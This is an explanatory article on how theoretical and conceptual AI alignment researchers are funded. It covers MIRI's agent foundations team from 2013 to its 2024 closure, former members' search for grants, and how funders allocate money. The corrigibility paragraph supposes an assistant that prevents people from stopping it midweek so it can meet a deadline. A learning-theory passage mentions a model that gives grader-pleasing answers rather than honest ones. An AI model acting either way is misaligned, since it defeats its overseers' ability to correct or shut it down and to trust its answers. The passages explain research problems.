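# Paid positions for theoretical and conceptual alignment researchers

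## Theoretical and conceptual alignment research and how it is paid for

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of it is empirical, meaning that researchers train or test existing AI models and report the results. A much smaller group works without experiments. Theoretical alignment researchers produce definitions, theorems and proofs, while conceptual alignment researchers produce arguments, distinctions and analyses of how AI systems could go wrong. The two kinds of work overlap, since a definition usually begins as an argument about what a word should cover.

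Within theory, agent foundations is the study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, in terms general enough to cover AI systems far more capable than people. Learning theory is the mathematics of what a system can learn, how much data it needs, and how it behaves on new cases. It predates concern about alignment and is an established part of computer science and statistics. Agent foundations developed largely outside universities, and its researchers have had more trouble finding funding.

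### What the researchers do all day

Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) describes the working week of an independent researcher. Altair, who began independent research in early 2022, divided the job into five activities: attacking original problems, keeping up with other alignment research, learning mathematics, talking to other researchers and writing up results. Altair spent a few days at a time on one activity and, having no adviser or teammate to keep track, occasionally checked a log to see how the weeks were averaging out.

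One of the problems was to define optimization. Intuitively, optimization happens when something steers a system into a small region of its possible states. To formalize this idea, Altair kept a list of test cases, including a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution and human beings. A candidate definition has to classify these sensibly. The ball reaches the bottom of the hill from almost any starting point, so a definition based only on where things end up will put it in the same class as a person pursuing a goal. The theorist then has to accept that result or find the property that separates the two. With a good definition, someone might be able to examine a trained AI system and determine whether it contains an optimizer, and what it is optimizing for.

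Tiling, a more technical problem in the same field, is the question of when an AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor would preserve its safety properties. The name comes from the image of each version producing another like itself, as tiles repeat across a floor.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is about to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, but each action will come with a proof in T. To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove in T that whatever T proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. It shows that if T is strong enough to do arithmetic and proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof about an action only where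 T already yields a proof that the action is safe. It would have to find those proofs in advance, which defeats most of the purpose of building a more capable successor. The agent could give the successor a weaker system that T can prove sound, but the successor's own successor would need a still weaker one, and so on. Much of the work on tiling is a search for forms of reasoning that avoid these problems. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, has a separate entry for tiling, which names one researcher, Abram Demski, and estimates that the work occupies the equivalent of one to ten full-time people.

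Learning theorists worry about a different gap, between how a model behaves on its training examples and how it behaves on other inputs. The examples cover a small fraction of the inputs a model will meet in use, and infinitely many functions fit them equally well but disagree elsewhere. For example, a function that always answers honestly and one that gives whatever answer a grader would approve of could match on every training example and so get the same training score. Which one a training run produces depends on its inductive biases, the built-in tendencies to favor some functions over others that come from the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the order of the data. This is one of the main topics in *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI, most current explanations of such failures are made after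 the fact, and the institute wants theories that could have predicted them.

The same list includes a problem about rare errors. Some proposed methods for supervising an AI system come with a proof that the system will be honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is one in ten thousand, a system that takes a million actions will fail about a hundred times, and in a hospital even one failure may be unacceptable. AISI asks whether anyone can limit what a system can do in the remaining cases.

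One example of conceptual work is research on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI system or switch it off. Arb Research describes one line of work as clarifying why simple instruction-following does not make a system robustly corrigible. An assistant that obeys every instruction will stop when ordered to. But if it is told on Monday to finish a project by Friday, it has some reason to make sure nobody can stop it on Wednesday, and doing so need not break any instruction. A company could therefore train and test a system for obedience and never notice that it lacks a separate property, leaving people free to give orders.

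Conceptual researchers spend their days finding distinctions like that one, inventing cases where only one of the two properties holds, working out which training methods would produce which property, and answering objections. The result is usually an essay. Such work can fail in ways that its readers or its author can identify. For example, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, then published *Serious Flaws in CAST* about that proposal in 2025.

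### Why ordinary buyers of research rarely pay for it

A company that pays for research generally wants a product, a patent or a head start on its competitors. A definition of optimization provides none of these, and once published, it helps competitors just as much. If the theory works, its main benefit is preventing an accident, which helps everyone, including those who paid nothing. Economists would therefore expect private buyers to spend too little on such research.

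The argument is weaker for learning theory. AISI's research problems in this area include why some learning rates and batch sizes work better than others, and what determines the exponents in scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it. Good answers would save money for any developer of large models. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, also have more reason than other firms to want alignment research. But they assign few people to safety work of any kind. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

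Time is another obstacle. Altair expected even incremental results to take years and declined to give dates, because any estimate "would feel like a lie". Altair instead compared the work to a doctorate, with something fit to write up as a paper by the end of the third year and a substantial body of results, possibly negative, by the end of the sixth. On that timeline, a funder who renews support annually would have to renew it at least twice before seeing a paper.

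It is also hard to know what to look for in the meantime. One reader of Altair's agenda thought agent foundations was probably important but asked "how would we know if we were making real progress?" Another replied that pressure for quick feedback would push researchers towards whatever is easy to measure, and pointed out that Einstein was puzzling over light at 16 and had nothing publishable for about ten years. That is a fair point about how some discoveries happen, but it is less help to a funder, who has to choose among researchers before knowing whose ideas will succeed. Experiments are the usual way to settle such doubts, but Altair thought that running them at that stage would be for show.

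Expert review does not solve the problem, because there are so few experts. If fewer than ten people work on a topic, the only qualified referees are likely to be the applicant's collaborators or rivals. An outsider can check whether a proof is correct, but deciding whether the theorem bears on real AI systems takes judgement, as does nearly all evaluation of conceptual work.

Universities support plenty of research that has no product and takes years, but this work doesn't fit neatly into one department. Altair's main tools were probability theory, computability theory (the study of what any step-by-step procedure can do) and dynamical systems (the study of how states change over time). The problems came from AI, and neighbouring topics such as decision theory belong partly to philosophy. A hiring committee in any of these subjects would see a candidate who spends much of the week on another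 subject, and whose results may not count as deep by the committee's standards. Altair later titled an essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*.

Philanthropists, the remaining funders, have had doubts too. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a database of 323 events in the field's history, dates the decline of agent foundations to 2020 and 2021. By then it was clear that powerful AI would probably come from large neural networks, and according to the accompanying analysis, agent theory that ignored them stopped convincing donors. The share of recorded events in "foundations and strategy", which also includes forecasting and the study of global risks, fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The early period contains only nine events, which makes the drop look more dramatic than it should. The database also covers only events that the compiler happened to collect,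 so it doesn't measure how many theorists were working, and the explanation about donors is an interpretation of the timing.

### Four forms of pay

Theoretical and conceptual alignment researchers get their income in one of four ways. A post is a salaried research job expected to last a year or more. An individual grant funds one researcher for a set period, outside employment. A fellowship is a fixed period of paid and usually mentored research, with no promise of a job. University positions range from doctoral places to tenured professorships. These are roughly the typical terms, but they vary a good deal by country and funder.

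| Form of pay | Length | Security | Benefits | Choice of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | A year or more, often open-ended | Good while the employer has money and still wants the work | Usually a pension, paid leave and any insurance the employer offers | Within the employer's research agenda, which may be broad or narrow |
| Individual grant | Commonly some months to two years | Ends on a fixed date; more money means a new application | Usually none, unless the researcher budgets for them | Wide, within the proposal |
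| Fellowship | Mostly weeks or months | Ends on a fixed date | A stipend, sometimes with housing, travel or an office | Often a mentor's topic or the programme's theme |
| University position | About three to six years for a doctorate, one to three for a postdoctoral job, indefinite with tenure | Fixed-term until tenure, then very strong | Usually full for staff; students' terms differ | Depends on a supervisor at first; very wide with tenure |

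A grant is worth less than a salary of the same size, because the grantee may have to pay for health insurance, a pension and taxes out of it, and has no employer to provide sick pay. Many donors can give only to charities, so a grant may pass through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers donations for people or projects that are not charities. The sponsor usually keeps a percentage.

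In return, the grantee gets freedom. Altair had no external commitments, so could drop a line of work as soon as it stopped looking worthwhile. Employees can rarely do that. Most doctoral students and junior academics can't either, because the students need a supervisor able to judge the topic and the academics need publications that their department respects. Tenure offers the best terms for slow, speculative work, but a researcher has to spend perhaps a decade meeting other people's standards to get it.

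The lengths in the table matter because the first substantial paper takes three years. A fellowship ends before the research has properly begun. Individual grants can cover the period only if a researcher wins several in a row, and each application takes time and requires some sign of progress. A doctorate fits best, provided that a department will accept the topic, and a post also fits if the employer stays in operation for long enough.

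### How many people do it

The most detailed recent count is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimated the full-time equivalent staff at each. His total for organisations active in 2025 was about 620, roughly double his figure for 2022. He labelled each organisation with a single area. Adding up his entries for active organisations by area gives the following totals, which come to 624, slightly more than his own sum.

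| Area, by McAleese's labels | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 210 |
| Interpretability (what happens inside models) | 122 |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control (getting safe use out of untrusted models) | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
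| Interdisciplinary | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Theoretical AI safety research | 4 |
| Six smaller areas | 16 |

Twelve people, about 2% of the total, have a label that clearly means theory. Eight are in agent foundations, at three small groups, Dovetail Research (five), CORAL (two) and Orthogonal (one). The other four are at the Alignment Research Center. The count excludes ten more people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because McAleese says its technical work ended in 2024.

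Twelve is too low, mainly because of how the researchers are labelled. All eight people at Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of learning theory to neural networks, appear under interpretability. All fifty at the UK's AI Security Institute appear under evaluations, although it also has theorists. There is no label for conceptual research. McAleese put some groups that work largely by argument, such as Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk, on a separate list of non-technical organisations. Grant-funded independent researchers are mostly absent because he was counting organisations, though a couple are listed individually.

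The total is also uncertain. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, while the table lists 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. Chinese groups are largely missing. The table also inflates the total by listing Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

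Arb Research counted people by research agenda, a set of connected problems that a person or group proposes to solve, so its count is more likely to include theorists inside larger organisations. In its theory section, it estimated that three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which attempts a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems. It estimated five to ten for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method works given enough data and computing power. It gave a range of one to ten for each of six other theory agendas, including tiling, and no figure for agent foundations as a whole. The eight estimates add up to between 14 and 73 people. But some people are listed more than once. Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling, and John Wentworth under both corrigibility and natural abstractions (the study of whether different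 minds arrive at the same concepts). The true number for those eight agendas is therefore probably well below 73, compared with Arb's estimate of more than 100 people testing models' capabilities.

The survey is based on public information and only about two hours of work per entry. By its own account, it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", the sort that someone can already write a paper about. It could easily have missed a theorist two years into a difficult question with nothing published. A reasonable guess from the two counts is a few dozen full-time theorists in 2025, in a field of at least 600. Neither McAleese nor Arb Research gives a separate figure for conceptual researchers. Both put the whole field's growth at around 20% a year, which would mean well over 700 people by late 2026 if it continued, but neither count shows whether theory grew with the rest.

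## MIRI and its agent foundations team, 2013 to 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, was the main employer in agent foundations for about ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that such a system would not be benevolent by default, and the organisation turned to what people now call alignment. But from about 2006 to 2012 it focused mostly on outreach, including an annual conference.

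In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back on outreach and concentrate on mathematics. It favoured theorems over conceptual work from the start, partly because theorems were easier to commission. Few people knew enough to write good analyses of AI strategy, and MIRI thought valuable philosophical work was just as hard to buy. But a clearly stated mathematical problem could interest any mathematician with the right background, whether or not they worried about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

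### Hiring through workshops

At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher, according to its *2013 in Review*. It was short of money for salaries, and its managers wanted to find out cheaply how to produce mathematical research before committing to any hires. A small workshop cost about $5,000.

MIRI modeled its workshops on a week in November 2012 when four people worked out a new probabilistic logic. The logic offers a way around Tarski's theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements. MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. Its staff judged 60 of 227 serious applications promising, and 23 of those 60 applicants attended that year. Including people who came by other routes, there were 35 participants. Fifteen had doctorates, and only three held university posts at assistant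 professor level or above. Almost all were under 30, and MIRI wanted older researchers. The established researchers it approached often complained that its work was not formal enough or took too much effort to follow.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wanted researchers who cared about alignment, and enough support staff to handle grant applications and event planning for them. He thought that university academics could do much of MIRI's research as ordinary logic or computer science, but he had noticed that people who took up a problem only because it was interesting tended to drift towards versions that were no use for alignment.

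Muehlhauser (2014), in *One Medical Expansion of MIRI*, announced that Benya Fallenstein, who had attended four workshops, and Nate Soares would join MIRI as full-time researchers. Soares recalled in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* that he had studied several of the textbooks on MIRI's recommended list, attended the December 2013 workshop while working at Google, and received an offer soon afterwards. By the summer of 2015 he was running the organisation.

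Workshops became the normal route to a research job at MIRI. A MIRI careers notice told mathematicians to apply for a workshop rather than directly for a research post. Someone who did well could then work part-time on MIRI's problems as a contractor, and a full-time offer might follow if both sides were happy. MIRI also paid the expenses of independent study groups in other cities and tracked who did well in them.

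In 2015 MIRI added a free three-week summer programme. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training charity that had split off from MIRI, ran it on MIRI's behalf (CFAR, 2015). Scott Garrabrant, then finishing a mathematics doctorate at UCLA, stood out there and went on to post many new results on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for this research. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) announced his appointment together with those of Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked as a trader, and Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer who had attended the earliest workshops. Jessica Taylor had joined a few weeks before, after months of working with MIRI in her spare time. MIRI had repeatedly watched people work on its problems before offering them jobs. That is a sensible way to choose researchers when credentials are little guide to ability, though it favours people who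 can spend evenings and holidays on the problems before being hired.

In a public question session, MIRI (2016) described research fellows as permanent, like faculty, and assistant research fellows as junior staff on fixed terms of one to two years, like postdocs. It hoped to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers. The following March, it hired two more people from Google, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff (MIRI, 2017).

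### What the researchers produced

One early result concerned programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Suppose two copies of a program play each other, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the other will cooperate. Let C be the statement "this program cooperates". The code implies that if T proves C, then C is true, and T is strong enough to prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, which also gets in the way of tiling, T therefore proves C. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, with no need for trust or repeated play.

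The best-known result was logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market and guarantees that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Soares considered it serious progress on two, perhaps three, of the five big open problems he had named a year earlier.

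Outsiders were less sure what it was for. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it important, but reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became MIRI's largest reported funder in 2020, had been unimpressed by results leading up to it. The foundation's technical advisers also doubted that decision theory or reasoning under logical uncertainty would matter for safety. Soares attributed part of the dispute to "diverging inchoate mathematical intuitions".

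Later work was more about finding the right concepts. Garrabrant and Abram Demski's *Embedded Agency* set out the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how someone chooses to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism covers reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of that year.

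### The retreat from research, 2020 to 2022

By then agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main project. In 2017 it had started a second programme to look for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than neural networks trained in the usual way. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) appealed for software engineers to work on it and explained a decision to keep most new research private by default. The programme was expensive, and tax filings on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page show that MIRI's spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020. The highest earner in 2020 was Edward Kmett, a programmer, at about $400,000, roughly three times what Soares earned as executive director. Open Philanthropy paid for a large share of the expansion despite its advisers' doubts about the theory. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records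 a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, and further support brought its total for 2020 to $4.38 million.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue, and Soares could not tell whether it had failed because of poor execution, a flawed theory or the difficulty of the subject. Soares also argued that if advanced AI might arrive soon, research this slow was not worth finishing and it would be better to look for something else. Some staff left.

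The engineering programme had failed, but the agent foundations researchers carried on. Soares's argument about speed applied to them at least as well, since their work had never been likely to produce quick results. Over the next two years MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan and kept supporting the theorists on a smaller scale. They thought no research direction had a significant chance of success, but that several had a small chance and were worth funding. MIRI's total spending fell to $5.3 million in 2022.

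### The decision to part ways

In 2023 MIRI's leaders found a strategy they preferred. After the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public took the risk of human extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had taken over from Soares as chief executive, announced new priorities. MIRI would work for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its views to a wide audience, and continue a portfolio of research, which would probably rank below the other two.

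The announcement gave no sign that the theorists were about to leave. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. A dissenting note attached to the announcement argued that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage, and that its experience in agent foundations could supply theoretical frameworks for safety standards. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported that Lisa Thiergart had joined to manage the research programme, and that MIRI was hiring for its communications team.

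Two months later MIRI told its newsletter subscribers that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. It said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and backed the team, had become steadily more doubtful that such work would produce significant results in the time available, though it called the team's research "stellar". Some MIRI staff still count the team among the organisation's successes.

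In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median forecast was nine years. That is longer than Altair's six-year plan, but it leaves little time to turn the results into a method that an AI company could use. The forecast supports the leaders' pessimism, but not conclusively, since someone who thought the theory essential could see it as a reason to hurry.

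Senior managers first considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, funded by donations restricted to that purpose. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a forecasting group. The leadership concluded that parting ways "made the most sense", and MIRI gave no separate reason in its announcement for rejecting either alternative.

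One possible reason is that a new focus might have meant something like the work on safety standards that the dissenting note proposed, which is a different job from the one Garrabrant and Demski had taken. Another is that fiscal sponsorship would have taken some of MIRI's administrative time and left it legally responsible for a project its leaders no longer believed in. Neither seems a large obstacle, and MIRI's sponsorship of AI Impacts shows that it could handle the second.

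Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, and later the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of the research time in the first half of the year.

### Money and belief

An employer that closes a team has often run out of money. MIRI had not, as the ProPublica figures show.

| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
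|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 |

MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, the year after Soares declared its main research programme a failure. That was by far its best year for donations, and the amount exceeded the total for 2013 to 2019. Its net assets were about $2 million in 2014, when it hired its first full-time theorists, and between $15 million and $20 million when it let the team go.

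MIRI's audited *Financial Statements* (2025) show that research spending fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $3.2 million in 2024, while outreach rose from $0.9 million to $1.8 million and general management from $0.9 million to $1.5 million. Total spending fell by only 8%, as MIRI moved money from research to outreach and management. It ended 2024 with $15.2 million in net assets. Donors had restricted the use of $6.3 million of that, which left about $9 million for MIRI to spend as it chose.

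The team would not have been expensive to keep. Garrabrant's salary and benefits were about $207,000 in 2023. Five researchers on those terms would have cost about $1 million a year before overheads, less than a sixth of what MIRI spent in 2024. The filings for 2024 list higher amounts for the team's two best-known members, although both left halfway through the year: $296,735 in pay and $222,834 in other compensation for Garrabrant, and $169,915 and $132,111 for Demski. Severance would explain these sums, but the listing doesn't give a reason.

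Money did matter in a weaker sense, because MIRI could not spend a theorist's salary on a writer or a policy researcher. From 2022 to 2024 it took in less than $2 million a year and relied mainly on money it had received in 2021. At the end of 2024 MIRI put its reserves at $16 million, just over two years' spending and close to the minimum it liked to hold. It also did not know whether donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for political work. But MIRI was hiring for other teams when it chose to drop this one. If its leaders had been as confident as they were in 2015, they could have used the same reserves to keep the theorists employed for years.

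### What a pause would be for

A reader of the June newsletter found the decision hard to reconcile with MIRI's new purpose. The reader argued that a pause in AI development helps by giving people time to do something in particular. If people have to solve certain problems before anyone can safely build a superhuman system, an organisation campaigning for a pause should want researchers working on those problems and at least be willing to sponsor them.

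Soares and Yudkowsky held the unusual view that during a pause, people of present-day intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then let the enhanced people work on alignment. Those people would presumably benefit from inheriting as much relevant work as possible.

MIRI's leaders said they lost hope in agent foundations because the research would take too long, but their campaign for a pause would remove that deadline if it succeeded. To hold both positions comfortably, they had to believe that a pause was unlikely, that the work had little promise even with decades to spare, or that other people would do it anyway.

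A MIRI staff member, apparently Rob Bensinger, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though he was glad the field existed. He added that MIRI was open to any promising project that suited it, whether or not it concerned alignment and whether it would pay off with a pause or without one.

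That reasonably explains why MIRI stopped spending its own money, because a charity can favour research in general and still turn down a particular programme. It doesn't explain why MIRI refused to act as fiscal sponsor, since other donors would have paid the salaries and MIRI's leadership would not have needed much hope for the research itself. Another reader asked what sort of alignment work would now qualify, and whether MIRI was setting an especially high standard for it. These are the right questions, because a standard that agent foundations could not meet after ten years at MIRI would exclude most other theory too.

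Some people who cared about the research came to think that the split was good for it. One had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that AI systems might soon be able to help with alignment research and that the theory should be ready for them. After talking to the team, the writer dropped the letter and concluded that agent foundations would be healthier in its own institution, where the researchers could raise money, control a budget and set their own agendas instead of working for an organisation that had no hope in their work. Another reader said that funders who disliked MIRI's call to shut down frontier AI development might support the same theorists elsewhere, and that MIRI could take more public risks without exposing the theorists to them.

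Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on a comparison between MIRI and an institution that did not yet exist. In June 2024 the team had no agreed leader or common agenda. The person with the unsent letter was trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship and expected that an umbrella organisation would at first host the researchers individually. Others thought this better than forcing them into one programme. The salaries stopped immediately, while the advantages of independence depended on somebody setting up the new institution. In August Demski still had no funding.

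### Alignment research at MIRI since the closure

MIRI was still supporting some alignment projects at the end of 2024, and in late 2025 it described what remained as a small amount of in-house technical work, so McAleese's description of its technical work as having ended in 2024 is slightly too strong. The cost of the remaining work is hard to estimate because MIRI does not publish a full list of its projects and their budgets. Its middle projection for 2026 was $8 million in total spending, including $2.3 million for research, but the research figure also covers most of its governance work, such as studying how countries could verify compliance with an agreement to halt AI development.

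MIRI advertised an eight-week research fellowship for early 2026, run by its Technical Governance Team, with a stipend of $1,200 a week and an opening week in Berkeley. MIRI's hiring plans for the year included communications and governance staff but no new theory team.

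## Former MIRI researchers and the grant system

In August 2024, Abram Demski had been unemployed for a little over a month. He had applied for grants and jobs but had not secured any, and he had decided to stop worrying about money for a while and return to research. Several people, including some at MIRI, had advised him to continue working on agent foundations rather than change subject. He described his situation in a post that asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website for making monthly payments to people whose work you like.

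He didn't expect Patreon to become his main income, though he would have liked it to, because supporters who already valued his research would have spared him from repeatedly justifying it in grant applications. But his top tier was at first $50 a month, so he needed about 167 people at that level to make $100,000 a year before fees. Readers noticed this and told him to offer larger amounts, and a $500 tier soon had its first subscriber. Seventeen supporters at that level would have been enough, but that many are hard to find in a small field. By the end of 2024 the page was bringing in about $2,000 a month.

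### A year of looking for a salary

In December 2024, Demski drafted *Understanding Trust*, a funding request on Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors choose which to pay for. He wrote that he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and would charge 60% of that, or $124,800 for a full year. Health insurance for himself and a dependant added $19,200, bringing the total to $144,000. He thought he could live on $100,000 with some compromises. With more than $144,000, he might have rented an office, because his workspace took up half of his bedroom. By comparison, MIRI spent about $207,000 in 2023 on salary and benefits for Scott Garrabrant, a comparable employee.

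Demski offered to mentor four students, give weekly talks on tiling and get some of the field's many unpublished results into print. His request also gave good reasons not to fund the work. He wrote that progress on tiling had been slow and would probably stay slow, that such abstract research often takes decades to reach an application, and that many people expect superintelligence within a few years. MIRI's leaders had given up on the team for much the same reason. Demski argued that the problem was neglected because, as far as he knew, he was the only person still working on it, apart from students he planned to take on.

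Demski had applied to two funders in the summer, around the time his job ended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then distributed money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave him a preliminary grant of $10,000 but later turned down his full application. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund known for small grants, still hadn't given him a definite answer by December. He had a doctorate in computer science, 12 peer-reviewed papers and seven years of full-time alignment research behind him, so a newcomer with the same topic could expect to do worse.

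Then he found a private donor by other means and left the request unpublished. Finding a suitable way to transfer the money took about six months and some lawyers' fees, partly because of tax, and he and the donor eventually came back to Manifund. He published the request in 2025 with a goal of $100,000, the amount he expected from that one donor.

### AFFINE and the other former team members

People who wanted a new home for the team had meanwhile set up an umbrella organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). In 2024 it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received only a relatively small amount, according to an organiser who gave no figure. The organiser expected the researchers to keep applying separately while AFFINE looked for a better model. AFFINE has since moved into training, with a seminar in 2026.

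The 2025 grants went mostly to separate applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes seven grants for agent foundations and closely related theory.

| Recipient | Amount recommended | Charity receiving the money |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | MIRI and Ashgro, half each |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
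| David Lorell | $230,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 | Ashgro |
| CORAL | $140,000 | Ashgro |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | Ashgro |

The largest grant supports the programme of Sam Eisenstat, whom MIRI hired in 2017. Half of the money goes through MIRI, which a year earlier had considered acting as fiscal sponsor for the whole team but decided against it. MIRI may have had good reasons for treating one researcher differently from a group, but the arrangement makes paperwork a less plausible explanation for the earlier decision.

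Neither Demski nor Garrabrant is on the list by name. Either could still have received money, since AFFINE's grants could support people not named on the list, and private gifts usually leave no public record. Demski's gift is known only because he chose a public website to receive it. If the extra compensation that MIRI reported for Garrabrant in 2024 was severance, it could have supported him for a year or more. The public grant records covered here don't show who has paid him since.

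### How an individual grant works

Applications are often short. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform where several donors consider the same applications and share the cost of the ones they like. Its form has four required sections, which applicants can keep editing after they submit it. Manifund asks for a public proposal, which anyone can read and criticise. Most of the work comes from applying repeatedly. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a shared funding database, says critically that applicants fill in similar forms for several funders. *Lightcone Commons* says the average charitable grant application takes more than six months to process, though the platform has an interest in making the alternatives look slow.

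At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people called speculators can approve quick grants from their own budgets. A speculation grant guarantees that the fund will consider the application in its next main round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Demski's $10,000 was a speculation grant, so he had passed the usual first test before the fund turned him down.

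The main round uses the S-process, short for simulation process. For each application, an evaluator enters a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curves normally slope downwards, because the first $100,000 might let a theorist work for most of a year while the next $50,000 pays for an office. Each dollar of the evaluator's money goes to the application where, according to the curves, it would do the most good.

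Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 to divide between a theorist and a workshop. She values the first dollar to the theorist at 10 points and the first dollar to the workshop at 6, and each value falls by one point for every $20,000 that recipient gets. The theorist gets the first $80,000. Another dollar is then worth 6 points in either place, so the remaining $120,000 is split evenly. The theorist ends up with $140,000 and the workshop with $60,000, and the next dollar would be worth 3 points in either place.

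The donor enters similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much money to entrust to each before another evaluator's choices look better. Evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves, software calculates the grants, and the donor can make final changes. In 2025 the fund also created an artificial evaluator by averaging everyone's curves.

With this method, one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this, because it prefers projects that excite at least one evaluator to projects that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025 it had three groups of evaluators: Main, Freedom and Fairness. AFFINE's algorithm design project got nothing from Main or Fairness, but it got $64,000 from Freedom and $15,000 from the artificial evaluator. A committee that needed a majority might have rejected it. The method suits a field with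 few qualified referees, who rarely agree about which theory matters.

It also makes the choice of evaluators important. The Main group in 2025 included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who had been among MIRI's leaders when it parted with the team. The group still gave $251,000 to Eisenstat's programme, though the published figures don't show which members supported it. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky are also among the evaluators for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Donors there can follow another evaluator, so a sceptical one can't veto a theorist's grant.

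Lightcone Commons also has donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away in that round. Suppose a theorist asks for $144,000. A donor giving away $10 million is willing to fund the first $100,000, and a donor giving away $5 million is willing to fund all of it. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller donor covers the remaining $44,000, so the larger donor pays about $66,700 and the smaller about $77,300. Without a rule like this, each donor has a reason to wait and hope that the other pays first, which delays the applicant's funding.

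After the decision, the money needs a legal way to reach the researcher, often through a fiscal sponsor, which is why every individual in the table above has a charity beside their name. According to Habryka, Lightcone Commons checks whether an individual's work counts as charitable and acts as fiscal sponsor if it does. If it doesn't, a separate company can sign a contract with the researcher, but only some donors can pay that way. Fees add 5% to the grant, so donors pay $151,200 for the theorist to receive $144,000. Demski's arrangements took six months, which shows the value of having a process already in place.

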